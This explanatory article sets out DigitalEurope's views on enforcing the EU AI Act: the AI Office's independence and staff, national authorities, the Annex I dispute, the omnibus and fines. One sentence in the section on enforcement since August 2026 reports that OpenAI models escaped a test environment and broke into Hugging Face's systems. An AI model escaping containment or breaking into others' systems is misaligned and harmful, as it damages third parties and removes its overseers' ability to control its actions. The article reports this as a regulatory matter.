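# DigitalEurope's views on how the EU AI Act should be enforced: the AI Office, national authorities, fines and timing

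## DigitalEurope and the system that enforces the AI Act

DigitalEurope is a Brussels trade association that represents technology and industrial companies before EU institutions. It began in 1999 as an association of information and communications technology manufacturers and took its present name in 2009. Since 2021 it has published a series of papers on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Many of its requests concern enforcement: which authorities should check compliance, what powers they should have, how large fines should be, and what guidance companies need before the obligations apply.

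### Members and interests

In late November 2026 DigitalEurope counted 137 corporate members and 45 national trade associations from 36 European countries. It says its membership includes more than 56,000 businesses, nearly all of which belong through a national association such as Numeum in France or ZVEI in Germany. Corporate membership is growing quickly. DigitalEurope's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) put it at 105 companies, and it had reached 120 by February 2026.

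DigitalEurope's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, before it drafted the law. In DigitalEurope's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021), her reaction to the draft on the day it appeared, she welcomed its risk-based approach as the one her group had recommended. The executive board above her has 20 members, half from companies and half from national associations. The board that DigitalEurope (2026) announced on 1 July has a president from Schneider Electric and members from Siemens, SAP, Cisco, Nokia, Ericsson and Philips, among others.

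The association has a direct stake in how the Act is enforced, because its members fall under every branch of the system. The October 2023 paper lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop the large models that the Commission supervises. It also lists Siemens and Bosch, which make industrial products covered by EU product-safety law, and Workday, which sells human-resources software. It does not list OpenAI or the French developer Mistral. DigitalEurope's 2025 and 2026 papers on the Act give the number of members but don't name them, so most of these memberships are certain only for 2023. Siemens is still a member and has a seat on the new board.

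Whose interests carry the most weight within DigitalEurope is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, has described it as a voice of "Big Tech". In a reply of 23 February 2026, DigitalEurope (2026) called this incorrect, saying that large technology companies are a small part of its membership, that each member has one vote, and that all corporate members pay the same fee. A lobbying disclosure filed with the US Senate describes the association more narrowly, as "representing leading US and EU technology companies". Equal votes and fees give members the same formal weight, but they don't determine who supplies the staff and the drafts. DigitalEurope's papers from 2025 and 2026 lend the reply some support, since they discuss machinery and medical devices at length. So does its new board, on which none of the four big American model developers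 has a seat.

### Who supervises what

The AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and the 27 member states. In *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), Tristan Marcelin, a researcher at the European Parliament, calls the result a hybrid and explains that the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems.

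That division depends on the difference between a model and a system. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products; Marcelin's examples include OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. An AI system is what someone uses, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act bans a few uses of AI systems, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to be identified as AI, and leaves the rest largely alone.

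A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is part of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of the first and AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of the second.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It has sole authority to enforce the Act's chapter on these models, wherever in the EU the provider sells them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models and any others the Commission designates, have extra duties, including model evaluation and risk assessment. The AI Office also writes guidance on the Act, and DigitalEurope objects to the same body both writing guidance and enforcing the rules.

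National competent authorities handle enforcement for a hiring tool. Each member state must name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. Before systems are sold, the notifying authority approves independent testing organisations, which then become "notified bodies" and may certify AI systems. It does not inspect the systems itself. A hiring tool normally does not need a notified body, because Article 43 of the Act lets its provider carry out the assessment internally.

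The market surveillance authority takes over once the tool is on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, monitor remotely, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to it. A country that appoints several of these authorities must name one as the single point of contact for the public and other governments.

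**AI inside a machine** is the most complicated case, because the machine already has its own safety law. DigitalEurope's *Digital simplification package* (2025) explains how Annex I sorts such products into two lists. For Section A, which in the 2024 text included machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, the AI Act applies directly, alongside the product law. For Section B, which includes cars and aircraft, the AI requirements apply only once the Commission writes them into the product law.

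A manufacturer under Section A follows the assessment procedure in the sectoral law for its product, with the AI Act's requirements added. If that procedure requires a notified body, the same body may check both sets of requirements, but only after a separate review of its fitness to do so under the AI Act. DigitalEurope's *Q&A* (2026) points out that the manufacturer has to engage two bodies if none has passed the reviews under both laws. After the sale, the authority that already enforces the sectoral law for the product normally oversees its AI as well.

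The AI omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, has since changed the route for machines. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval in June 2026. The text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June also amends the Machinery Regulation. DigitalEurope (2026) noted on 7 May that the deal on the omnibus changed the treatment of machinery but not of medical devices. The Section A procedure therefore still applies to medical devices.

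The **AI Board** has one representative from each member state, with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor as observers. It advises, shares expertise and helps national authorities cooperate, but it does not supervise companies and cannot fine them. Two other groups also give advice. A scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office and, on request, national authorities, and an advisory forum brings together members from industry, civil society and academia.

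Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company active in several countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. This "one-stop shop" obliges the other authorities to cooperate. The AI Act has no such arrangement for AI systems, and researchers cited by Marcelin expect the Act's mostly decentralised design to produce uneven enforcement.

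### One company, many authorities

Halden, an invented company, sells three products in Italy, Latvia and Ireland. The first is a general-purpose model. The second is a program that ranks job applicants, which Halden built on older software rather than its own model. The third is a surgical robot, a medical device under Section A, whose AI component halts the arm when it detects an error.

Halden answers only to the AI Office for the model. For the hiring tool, it answers to a market surveillance authority in each of the three countries. These authorities can vary widely. The Commission's list of contact points includes a cybersecurity agency in Italy, a consumer protection centre in Latvia and a government minister in Ireland. If a country has divided the work by sector, a body other than the contact point may decide Halden's case. For the robot, Halden may also answer to three more authorities,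 which are responsible for medical devices. Before it can sell the robot, it must also pay one notified body, and possibly two, to assess it, but these bodies are not enforcers.

That makes as many as seven authorities for three products in three countries. If Halden sold everything in all 27 member states, and each state assigned hiring tools and medical devices to separate authorities, there would be 55 authorities, one for the model and two in each state for the other products. That is the maximum. A country can give both jobs to one authority, and most authorities will never open a file on Halden. But those that do may interpret the same requirement differently.

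The Commission's omnibus proposal would have the AI Office supervise systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. If Halden had built its hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the proposal would have moved supervision of the tool from national authorities to the AI Office.

### Guidelines, implementing acts, standards and specifications

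The Act states most of its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Engineers and inspectors need more exact criteria, which can come from several kinds of document that differ in who writes them and in their legal force.

*Guidelines* explain how the Commission interprets the law. They do not bind companies or courts, although a company that departs from them takes a risk. The Commission has issued guidelines on the banned practices and on what counts as an AI system. A code of practice is also voluntary. One for general-purpose models has served in place of missing standards since August 2025.

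An *implementing act* is a binding measure in which the Commission sets uniform details for applying a law. For instance, the 2024 text of Article 72 required the Commission to adopt one with a template for the plans providers use to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. For the AI Act, these standards are drafted by JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, with input from industry experts. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. DigitalEurope (2021) describes how this works under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system of product rules. The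 law sets essential requirements, standards bodies turn them into technical specifications, and manufacturers build to those specifications, in most sectors without needing an outside assessor.

Standards therefore affect who checks a product as well as how. Some product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it applies harmonised standards. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, manufacturers of AI products under Section A can still do this only if they also apply harmonised standards covering the AI requirements. Otherwise, they have to go to a notified body.

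*Common specifications* are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself, by implementing act, under Article 41 when harmonised standards are missing, late or inadequate. They carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that uses another method must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If there are neither standards nor common specifications, a company can still prove compliance, but it has to build the whole case itself, which costs more and leaves it less certain of the result.

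### The original timetable

The 2024 text brought the Act into application in stages:

- **1 August 2024:** the Act entered into force.
- **2 February 2025:** the bans on certain AI practices began to apply, together with a duty on companies to promote AI literacy among their staff.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply. Member states had to name their authorities by the same day.
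- **2 August 2026:** the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring, and most transparency duties were due to apply. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were to start too.
- **2 August 2027:** the high-risk rules for products under Annex I were due to apply.

The AI omnibus later changed part of this timetable.

### The DigitalEurope papers

Six documents contain most of what the association has put on record about enforcement:

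- **6 August 2021:** initial findings on the proposed AI Act, a first assessment of the draft that the Commission had published in April.
- **5 December 2022:** DigitalEurope's *Joint Statement* (2022), which the association and its national members addressed to member states the day before the Council of the EU (2022) announced its negotiating position.
- **16 October 2023:** *AI Act trilogues*, written during the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission.
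- **4 June 2025:** *Digital simplification package*, recommendations ahead of the Commission's plan to simplify EU digital law.
- **16 February 2026:** DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026), a response to the Commission's proposal while Parliament and Council were still preparing their positions.
- **9 April 2026:** *Q&A*, a reply to critics of a plan to merge the two sections of Annex I, two weeks after Parliament had endorsed it.

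## The AI Office: independence, powers and staff

DigitalEurope has argued for enforcement at European level since the day the Commission published its draft law in April 2021. That month it warned against an implementation "once again spread over 27 national processes" and gave the GDPR as the example to avoid. The draft provided for a European AI Board but no AI Office. Bonefeld-Dahl welcomed the Board, provided that industry representatives joined it "on an equal footing with public stakeholders". Lawmakers did not give companies a seat on the Board.

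By October 2023, Parliament wanted an AI Office, while the Council wanted a Board. DigitalEurope did not take sides. It called a centralised European level "crucial" and wanted the Board and the Commission to have enough power to ensure consistent application across the EU. It had earlier requested equal seats, but now asked for "continuous and constructive exchanges" with industry and civil society. It did not object to the Commission's role, which it described at the time as coordinating and advising.

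The final Act gave the Commission much more than that, including sole power to investigate and fine the developers of general-purpose models. In June 2025 DigitalEurope asked for the AI Office to be made independent and given wider supervisory powers across the EU. The Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 included the wider powers but not the independence. In its response of February 2026, DigitalEurope accepted that supervision at EU level "can help generate more coherent enforcement", but only if the office became "fully independent", the Act's scope and burdens did not grow, and EU enforcement matched national enforcement for similar systems. This response was less supportive than the 2025 paper but not a reversal, because DigitalEurope had proposed the extra powers in 2025 for an office outside the Commission.

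### The argument for independence

DigitalEurope made the argument in June 2025 and repeated it almost unchanged eight months later. It has five steps:

1. The AI Office drafts implementing acts and guidance under the AI Act.
2. The same office interprets those rules, investigates companies and penalises them.
3. Combining these roles creates a conflict of interest.
4. The office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, inside the Commission, so political pressure can affect its decisions.
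5. The office should therefore become an independent body.

DigitalEurope describes the office's tasks accurately, except for who takes the decisions. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, point out that the AI Office has no legal personality and issues no binding decisions of its own, but prepares them for the Commission. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over model providers and requires it to entrust the work to the office. Enforcement is therefore somewhat more exposed to politics than DigitalEurope's wording suggests, because the commissioners are politicians and the decisions are legally theirs. To remedy this, lawmakers would have to take powers away from the Commission itself, not just move a directorate out of DG CONNECT.

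An agency outside the Commission would be better protected from politics, but it would still have a conflict of roles if it both wrote the guidance and imposed the fines. DigitalEurope has not said which tasks would stay with the Commission. Implementing acts probably would, since the EU treaties reserve them for the Commission and, in rare cases, the Council. Either the Commission or the agency could write the guidance.

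DigitalEurope named no enforcement decision that politics had distorted, and in February 2026 it could hardly have named one involving model providers, because the Commission's powers over them began only in August. Events since then lend some support to the concern about political influence. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil-society organisations, worried that the Commission would hold back, urged its President, Ursula von der Leyen, to use the AI Act's powers "with confidence and resolve". An independent office might well be tougher on large developers than the Commission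 is, which not every DigitalEurope member would welcome.

In a footnote, DigitalEurope wrote that independence mattered most for the staff in the AI safety unit who will evaluate models with systemic risk. It cited the UK's AI Safety Institute, which works separately from regulators and enforcers. The institute had no power to fine anyone, but it was part of a government department when DigitalEurope wrote, so the example supports separating model testing from enforcement but not from politics. A European equivalent would be a separate testing body, with the Commission still responsible for enforcement. The Act already allows a small step in this direction, since the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

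### The Industry Advisory Council

In its June 2025 paper, DigitalEurope also proposed an Industry Advisory Council to formally advise the independent AI Office. The office would have to consult the council but not follow its advice. Members would come from every part of the AI value chain. DigitalEurope did not specify who would choose them or which decisions would require consultation.

Industry already has a place in the Act's Advisory Forum, but DigitalEurope says it will probably have few seats there. It infers this from a comparable body, the European Data Innovation Board, which has three industry representatives. Novelli and colleagues instead see the Forum as "an institutionalised form of lobbying" that must also make room for non-commercial interests, a balance the proposed council would lack.

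Whether the office could consult the council and remain impartial depends on what it consults the council about. Companies know things about their products that officials don't, and the office could hear their views on draft guidance and still make the decision itself. Consulting them on an investigation or a fine would be harder to reconcile with impartiality, because members would be advising on their own cases or those of competitors. DigitalEurope described the council's purpose as keeping the Act's "implementation and refinement" close to business practice, which suggests a role in guidance, but it did not rule out consultation on investigations or fines.

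Even a council limited to guidance would give industry a second, compulsory hearing, and DigitalEurope proposed nothing equivalent for civil society. This would leave the office better protected from politicians than from the companies it supervises. Most of this problem would go away if the council could not discuss open cases, its advice were published and other groups had the same right to be heard. In February 2026, DigitalEurope again called for the office to be independent but did not mention the council.

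### The case for the Commission

The argument for direct enforcement by the Commission starts from experience with the GDPR, which DigitalEurope also cites. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that slowed GDPR cases, which depend on 27 national systems with unequal resources.

The Commission also has experience enforcing similar laws. It supervises the largest platforms itself under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Their duties began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. The DSA team could draw on years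 of competition enforcement, where the Commission also issues guidance, investigates and fines, subject to review by the EU courts. The combination of roles that DigitalEurope objects to is therefore normal in Brussels, and the objection applies to far more than AI, although being common doesn't make the arrangement impartial.

Setting up a separate agency would take time. DigitalEurope calculated that EU laws took about 20 months to negotiate on average in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, and that the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication. If the Commission had proposed an agency in November 2025, a law negotiated at the average pace would have been ready in mid-2027, almost a year after enforcement against model providers began. Recruitment would have come after that. An agency would also face a legal difficulty. Under EU case law going back to *Meroni* (1958), lawmakers can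 give an agency closely defined powers but not broad discretion, and deciding whether a developer has done enough about systemic risk involves a good deal of discretion.

Novelli and colleagues compare three designs: keeping AI tasks inside the Commission, giving them to an agency, and a hybrid in which a Commission department works with one or more agencies at arm's length. They favour the hybrid. They also cite research showing that most EU agencies keep strong ties to their "parent" department, so a new legal form would give the office less independence than DigitalEurope might expect. They think the office may need more autonomy if it takes on other AI laws. Their more immediate request is for clear records of what the office contributes to Commission decisions, because companies find it harder to challenge a decision when they can't see how officials reached it. Such records would help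 with part of DigitalEurope's complaint without requiring a new agency.

CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, welcomed the transfer of supervision to the AI Office in *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026) and did not ask for a separate agency. It was concerned about the Commission's proposed role in assessing some high-risk systems before sale. It wanted providers to be able to choose another assessor, and the Commission to meet independence standards when it acts as one. It also asked for a legal duty on regulators to promote innovation, which would push regulators towards industry's priorities rather than neutrality.

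### What the omnibus gave the AI Office

The final omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for certain AI systems built on their provider's own model and for certain systems in very large online platforms or search engines, according to the amended law reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*. The Commission had proposed these two groups. ChatGPT belongs to both, because OpenAI makes the model and the product, and the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some systems in these groups. The political deal of May listed law enforcement and border management among the exceptions, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI*, a company's summary.

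New Articles 75a to 75d let the office request information, evaluate these systems, order remedies and impose fines. They also include some of the procedural limits that companies usually want. Under Article 75c, for example, the office has five years to enforce a final decision, and it must formally close a case if it finds no grounds for a non-compliance decision. The detailed procedure was still a draft in November. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the draft's rules on companies' access to their case files in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but wanted more protection for outsiders who supply information. The Commission had adopted the corresponding rules for models on 20 July, according to Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026).

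The AI Office did not become independent. The amended Act still defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. DigitalEurope therefore got much of the centralisation it had sought in 2025, but not the independence it had set as a condition.

### Staff

DigitalEurope has said little about the AI Office's staffing. Its clearest statement dates from October 2023, before the office existed. Parliament wanted companies to notify the authorities when they judged that a system in a high-risk area posed no significant risk, and the authorities would then have three months to object. DigitalEurope expected hundreds of notifications a month and doubted that national authorities or "newly established bodies like the AI Office/Board" could handle them. It proposed reducing this work, rather than adding staff, by having companies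 document their own assessments and produce them on request. DigitalEurope's June 2025 paper asked for the office to supervise more, but neither that paper nor the one from February 2026 gives a figure for the staff the office needs.

Press reports from the start of enforcement gave two staffing figures that are easy to misread because they measure different things. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) said the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people".

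A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Next Web counted 36 in the safety team, and the small difference probably reflects the date or method of the count. The Associated Press's figure of 38 refers to additional posts that the Commission has proposed, which still depend on the EU's 2027 budget and had not been filled when enforcement began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* is consistent with this account, reporting 71 people in the two units together and about 40 more positions expected during 2027.

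The office has also not grown much beyond its original plan. In May 2024 the Commission announced that it would employ more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed earlier recruitment problems to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities. In November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 more people for central enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, according to Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025). The 38 posts now proposed are fewer, though the two figures may not cover the same work.

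The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The two enforcement units, which also supervise AI systems, have 72 people, according to the official, and would have about 110 with the new posts. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks.

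Criticism continued into the autumn. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of von der Leyen, considered enforcement "not on the level" he would like. Uuk also summarised a *New York Times* investigation, which found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement and that the safety unit had about 40 people.

The shortage makes the demand for independence harder to meet. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff and money, but Novelli and colleagues found no equivalent requirement for the AI Office, probably because lawmakers expected it to use DG CONNECT's staff and infrastructure. A separate agency would lose that support unless the EU budget replaced it.

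### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts had just met for the first time, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

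On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He argues that the requests show the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the code of practice or to comply with its contents in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. Christoph had suggested a similar opening in May, arguing that early requests to every signatory of the code would make supervision routine and expose gaps before they became accepted practice.

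The office has had more trouble with access to models. The Next Web reported in July that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. That month OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of it "from a corporate blog". More staff might have helped with access, but the break-in also exposed a limit in the law, which generally exempts testing before a model's release.

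Public reports up to early December describe information requests to model providers, but no fines. The requests are weak evidence of whether the Commission can enforce the Act impartially, because asking for documents carries little political risk. A decision on whether to fine a large American developer while the US government threatens retaliation would be much stronger evidence.

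## National authorities: fragmentation, powers and fines

In its first assessment of the draft AI Act, in August 2021, DigitalEurope argued that the law gave national authorities so much freedom that it could split the single market, which a single EU law was supposed to prevent. It wanted requirements clear enough to rule out "creative interpretation". In October 2023 it added that national authorities might lack the expertise to supervise compliance with such a complex law.

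Fragmented enforcement and a shortage of specialists make each other worse. A requirement such as an appropriate level of accuracy always leaves room for judgement. An authority with few specialists may demand far more evidence than it needs, or miss a fault that another country's inspectors would catch. A company selling one hiring tool across the EU would then have to satisfy the strictest interpretation or maintain several versions.

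### One authority or several

During the 2023 negotiations, Parliament wanted each country to have a single national supervisory authority, while the Commission and the Council would have let countries name several. DigitalEurope backed Parliament in a paper that also asked lawmakers to recognise existing product regulators automatically as the authorities for AI in machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, because these regulators already know their sectors and the companies in them.

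These requests fit together only if the single authority coordinates the others without making their decisions. A medical device regulator would then examine a surgical robot, and the single authority would help it interpret the AI Act as other regulators do. DigitalEurope described the single authority as "ensuring coordination", which is consistent with this arrangement, but did not say who would decide if the two disagreed. If the single authority could overrule the device regulator, manufacturers would lose much of the benefit of dealing with a body they know. If it could not, several bodies in each country would still interpret the Act.

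The final Act comes close to what DigitalEurope wanted. Product regulators are normally in charge of their own products, and each country has a single point of contact. However, the Act mentions single points of contact only four times and never defines their tasks (Pinto, 2025, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*).

### The state of national designations

Pinto surveyed all 27 EU countries in July 2025, shortly before the deadline for naming authorities. Thirteen had not announced any, and 21 had not yet put a bill before parliament. She attributes the delays to disputes over which body should get which powers, to slow legislation and to national politics, such as Germany's early election.

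She could compare plans for the other 14 countries, although the German and Bulgarian ones were unofficial. Four countries planned a single market surveillance authority and one planned 13. The 14 countries planned 70 in total, an average of five each. France later announced 17, and Ireland named about 15, according to Euronews (2025).

Countries also chose different kinds of authority. Nine of the 14 gave their data protection authority a role in market surveillance, while the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left theirs out. Germany's data protection authorities called this a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". A telecoms regulator and a data protection authority may well weigh the risks of the same system differently, so these choices are stronger evidence for DigitalEurope's concern than the number of authorities is.

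The law firm CMS gives a much larger number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which draws on the Commission's lists of national regulators for 38 product categories. Those categories include cosmetics, tobacco, textile labelling and crystal glass, none of which Annex I covers. The total also includes regional offices, such as an economic inspectorate in Madeira. CMS adds 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, but these can only demand documents and ask a market surveillance authority to run tests.

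Pinto's count, by contrast, is too low because it leaves out product regulators that a national AI law or plan does not name. At her average of five per country, the EU would have about 135 authorities. The true total is probably between 135 and 2,000, and any one company would deal with a small share of them.

Progress since 2025 has been slow. In March 2026 Marcelin found that only eight of the 27 single points of contact were on the European Commission's list. The Commission marked three of those, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. By 17 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, 12 had partly done so and six had designated neither.

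Germany's law took effect on 29 July and put the Federal Network Agency in charge of market surveillance and complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from the German certifiers' association, welcomed the concentration of supervision in one agency, which is similar to what DigitalEurope favoured in 2023. Pinto counted Denmark as one of two countries that had completed their designations in law by the 2025 deadline, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named its national supervisor. The Danish law of 2025 may have covered only the rules in force at the time.

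All this is strong evidence that countries are late and organise supervision differently. It is much weaker evidence on whether they will interpret the law differently, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and authorities have had no cases on which to disagree. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that their enforcement now tests the single market more than the rules themselves do. DigitalEurope also expects the trouble to come from enforcement.

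The Act partly addresses conflicts between national authorities. CMS explains that when one country acts against a system, the Commission or another country's authority can object, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. Supervision by the AI Office would avoid such conflicts, but only for systems within its remit.

### Independence from governments

DigitalEurope's papers focus mainly on whether national authorities will be consistent and skilled, while consumer groups worried more about who controls them. In 2024, the European consumer organisation BEUC sent a letter, *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*, to the head of DG CONNECT on behalf of 34 civil-society groups. The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, and BEUC feared that some of the first ones would not. Denmark had chosen an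 agency that also carries out the government's digital policy. In Italy, the head of the cybersecurity agency had appeared in a picture of a rally for the governing party.

BEUC asked the Commission to state that governments may not instruct any authority enforcing the Act, and that these authorities must be free from political and corporate pressure. It accepted that a ministry might control market surveillance for other products, but not for AI. This position is hard to reconcile with DigitalEurope's preference for existing product regulators.

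DigitalEurope argues that the AI Office should be independent because of the danger of political pressure. That danger is at least as great in a national ministry, yet DigitalEurope's papers of 2021, 2023 and 2025 do not ask for national authorities to be independent. Italy later chose its cybersecurity agency as its contact point. Ireland chose a minister, although Pinto says this is only until a new authority takes over.

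### The dispute over Annex I

In June 2025, DigitalEurope proposed a more radical change for AI inside products. It wanted to move every product law in Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that the AI requirements would apply to a medical device or a toy only through that product's own law. Under this plan, the Commission could not add requirements beyond those in the AI Act. DigitalEurope answered ten objections to the plan in its Q&A of April 2026.

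DigitalEurope argues that the AI Act duplicates the law on medical devices. The AI Act requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while the medical device law accepts a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. The two laws also use different tests for whether a software update is big enough to need a new assessment. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intend to seek approval under the AI Act, so manufacturers could face a queue.

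DigitalEurope estimated the cost of the two-track system at €31 billion over five years. For a company with 50 employees, it estimated almost €600,000 at the start and €150,000 a year after that. These figures are for the cost of the current system, not the savings from the merger. Much of that cost would remain after the merger, because DigitalEurope says all the high-risk requirements would still apply.

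The critics, as the Q&A reports them, came from several directions:

- **TÜV AI.Lab**, part of the certification industry, found that 11 of the 12 product laws in Section A contain no requirements specific to AI. It concluded that moving them would exempt those products in practice.
- **The TIC Council**, which represents testing and certification companies, warned of a regulatory gap lasting five to ten years.
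- **The German trade union confederation** feared for people who work alongside machines.
- **A coalition of 32 organisations**, including BEUC and European doctors' and hospital associations, warned of a gap in the protection of consumers and patients.
- **The AI Office** argued that the Act already lets manufacturers combine the two sets of tests and paperwork.

DigitalEurope replied that TÜV AI.Lab had described the laws as they stand, before any additions by the Commission. The Commission could make these through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that is quicker than amending 12 laws. DigitalEurope expected any extra delay to be "negligible", since standards and notified bodies were not ready for Section A either.

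This addresses the charge that the merger would abolish the requirements, but not the worry about delay. Section B set no general deadline for its laws to take on the AI requirements, and even the omnibus says only that they will do so "in due course". DigitalEurope also pointed out that nobody complains of inconsistent AI rules for the cars and aircraft in Section B, but that proves little while the laws covering them still lack the requirements. It cited Parliament's upper limit on what the product laws could demand, without mentioning a matching minimum.

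DigitalEurope noted that certifiers earn more when manufacturers have to use them, but its own members would gain if manufacturers did not have to. It wrote that it did not want to eliminate any conformity assessment, but it expected the merger to let more manufacturers assess their own products, so that costs would "drop dramatically".

The omnibus made the change DigitalEurope wanted, but only for machinery. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission can add AI requirements to that regulation instead. Under Recital 42 of the omnibus, those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028, which partly addresses the critics' concern about an open-ended gap.

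For the products that remain in Section A, the final EU regulation eases the problems DigitalEurope described. The Commission may limit AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies approved under a product law may, under certain conditions, assess AI in those products without first obtaining separate approval. The regulation also confirms that manufacturers can still assess their own products if the product law allows it and they rely on harmonised standards. It narrows the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or better performance, which should keep some products out of the high-risk category.

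### Powers DigitalEurope wants to limit

**Measures against compliant systems.** Article 82 lets a national authority order a company to deal with the risk from an AI system that meets the Act's requirements if the authority finds that it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. In 2021 and 2023 DigitalEurope asked for common best practices on such orders. By 2025 it wanted lawmakers to delete the power. It argued that companies would face different obligations if only some countries used it, and that the Act's scope would grow unchecked if countries copied one another.

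The case for Article 82 is that standards and tests mostly cover failures that people have already thought of. Suppose the hiring tool from Halden, the invented company, passes every test and then turns out to mark down applicants with career gaps, many of whom had been seriously ill. Without Article 82, the authority would have to prove a breach before it could act. The New Legislative Framework includes the same power in its model rules for products, so deleting it from the AI Act would shield AI systems from intervention that other products face. The Commission also reviews each measure. DigitalEurope calls that review vague and limited, but this is a better argument for strengthening the review than for removing the power.

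Article 74(13) lets a market surveillance authority see the source code of a high-risk system if this is necessary to assess compliance and if documents, data and tests have proved insufficient. Article 92(3) lets the Commission request source code when evaluating a general-purpose model. In 2021 and 2023 DigitalEurope wanted access only as a last resort, which is roughly what Article 74(13) provides. In 2025 it asked for both powers to be removed, saying that authorities could not protect the code from leaks and that access would conflict with trade agreements, such as the one between the EU and Japan.

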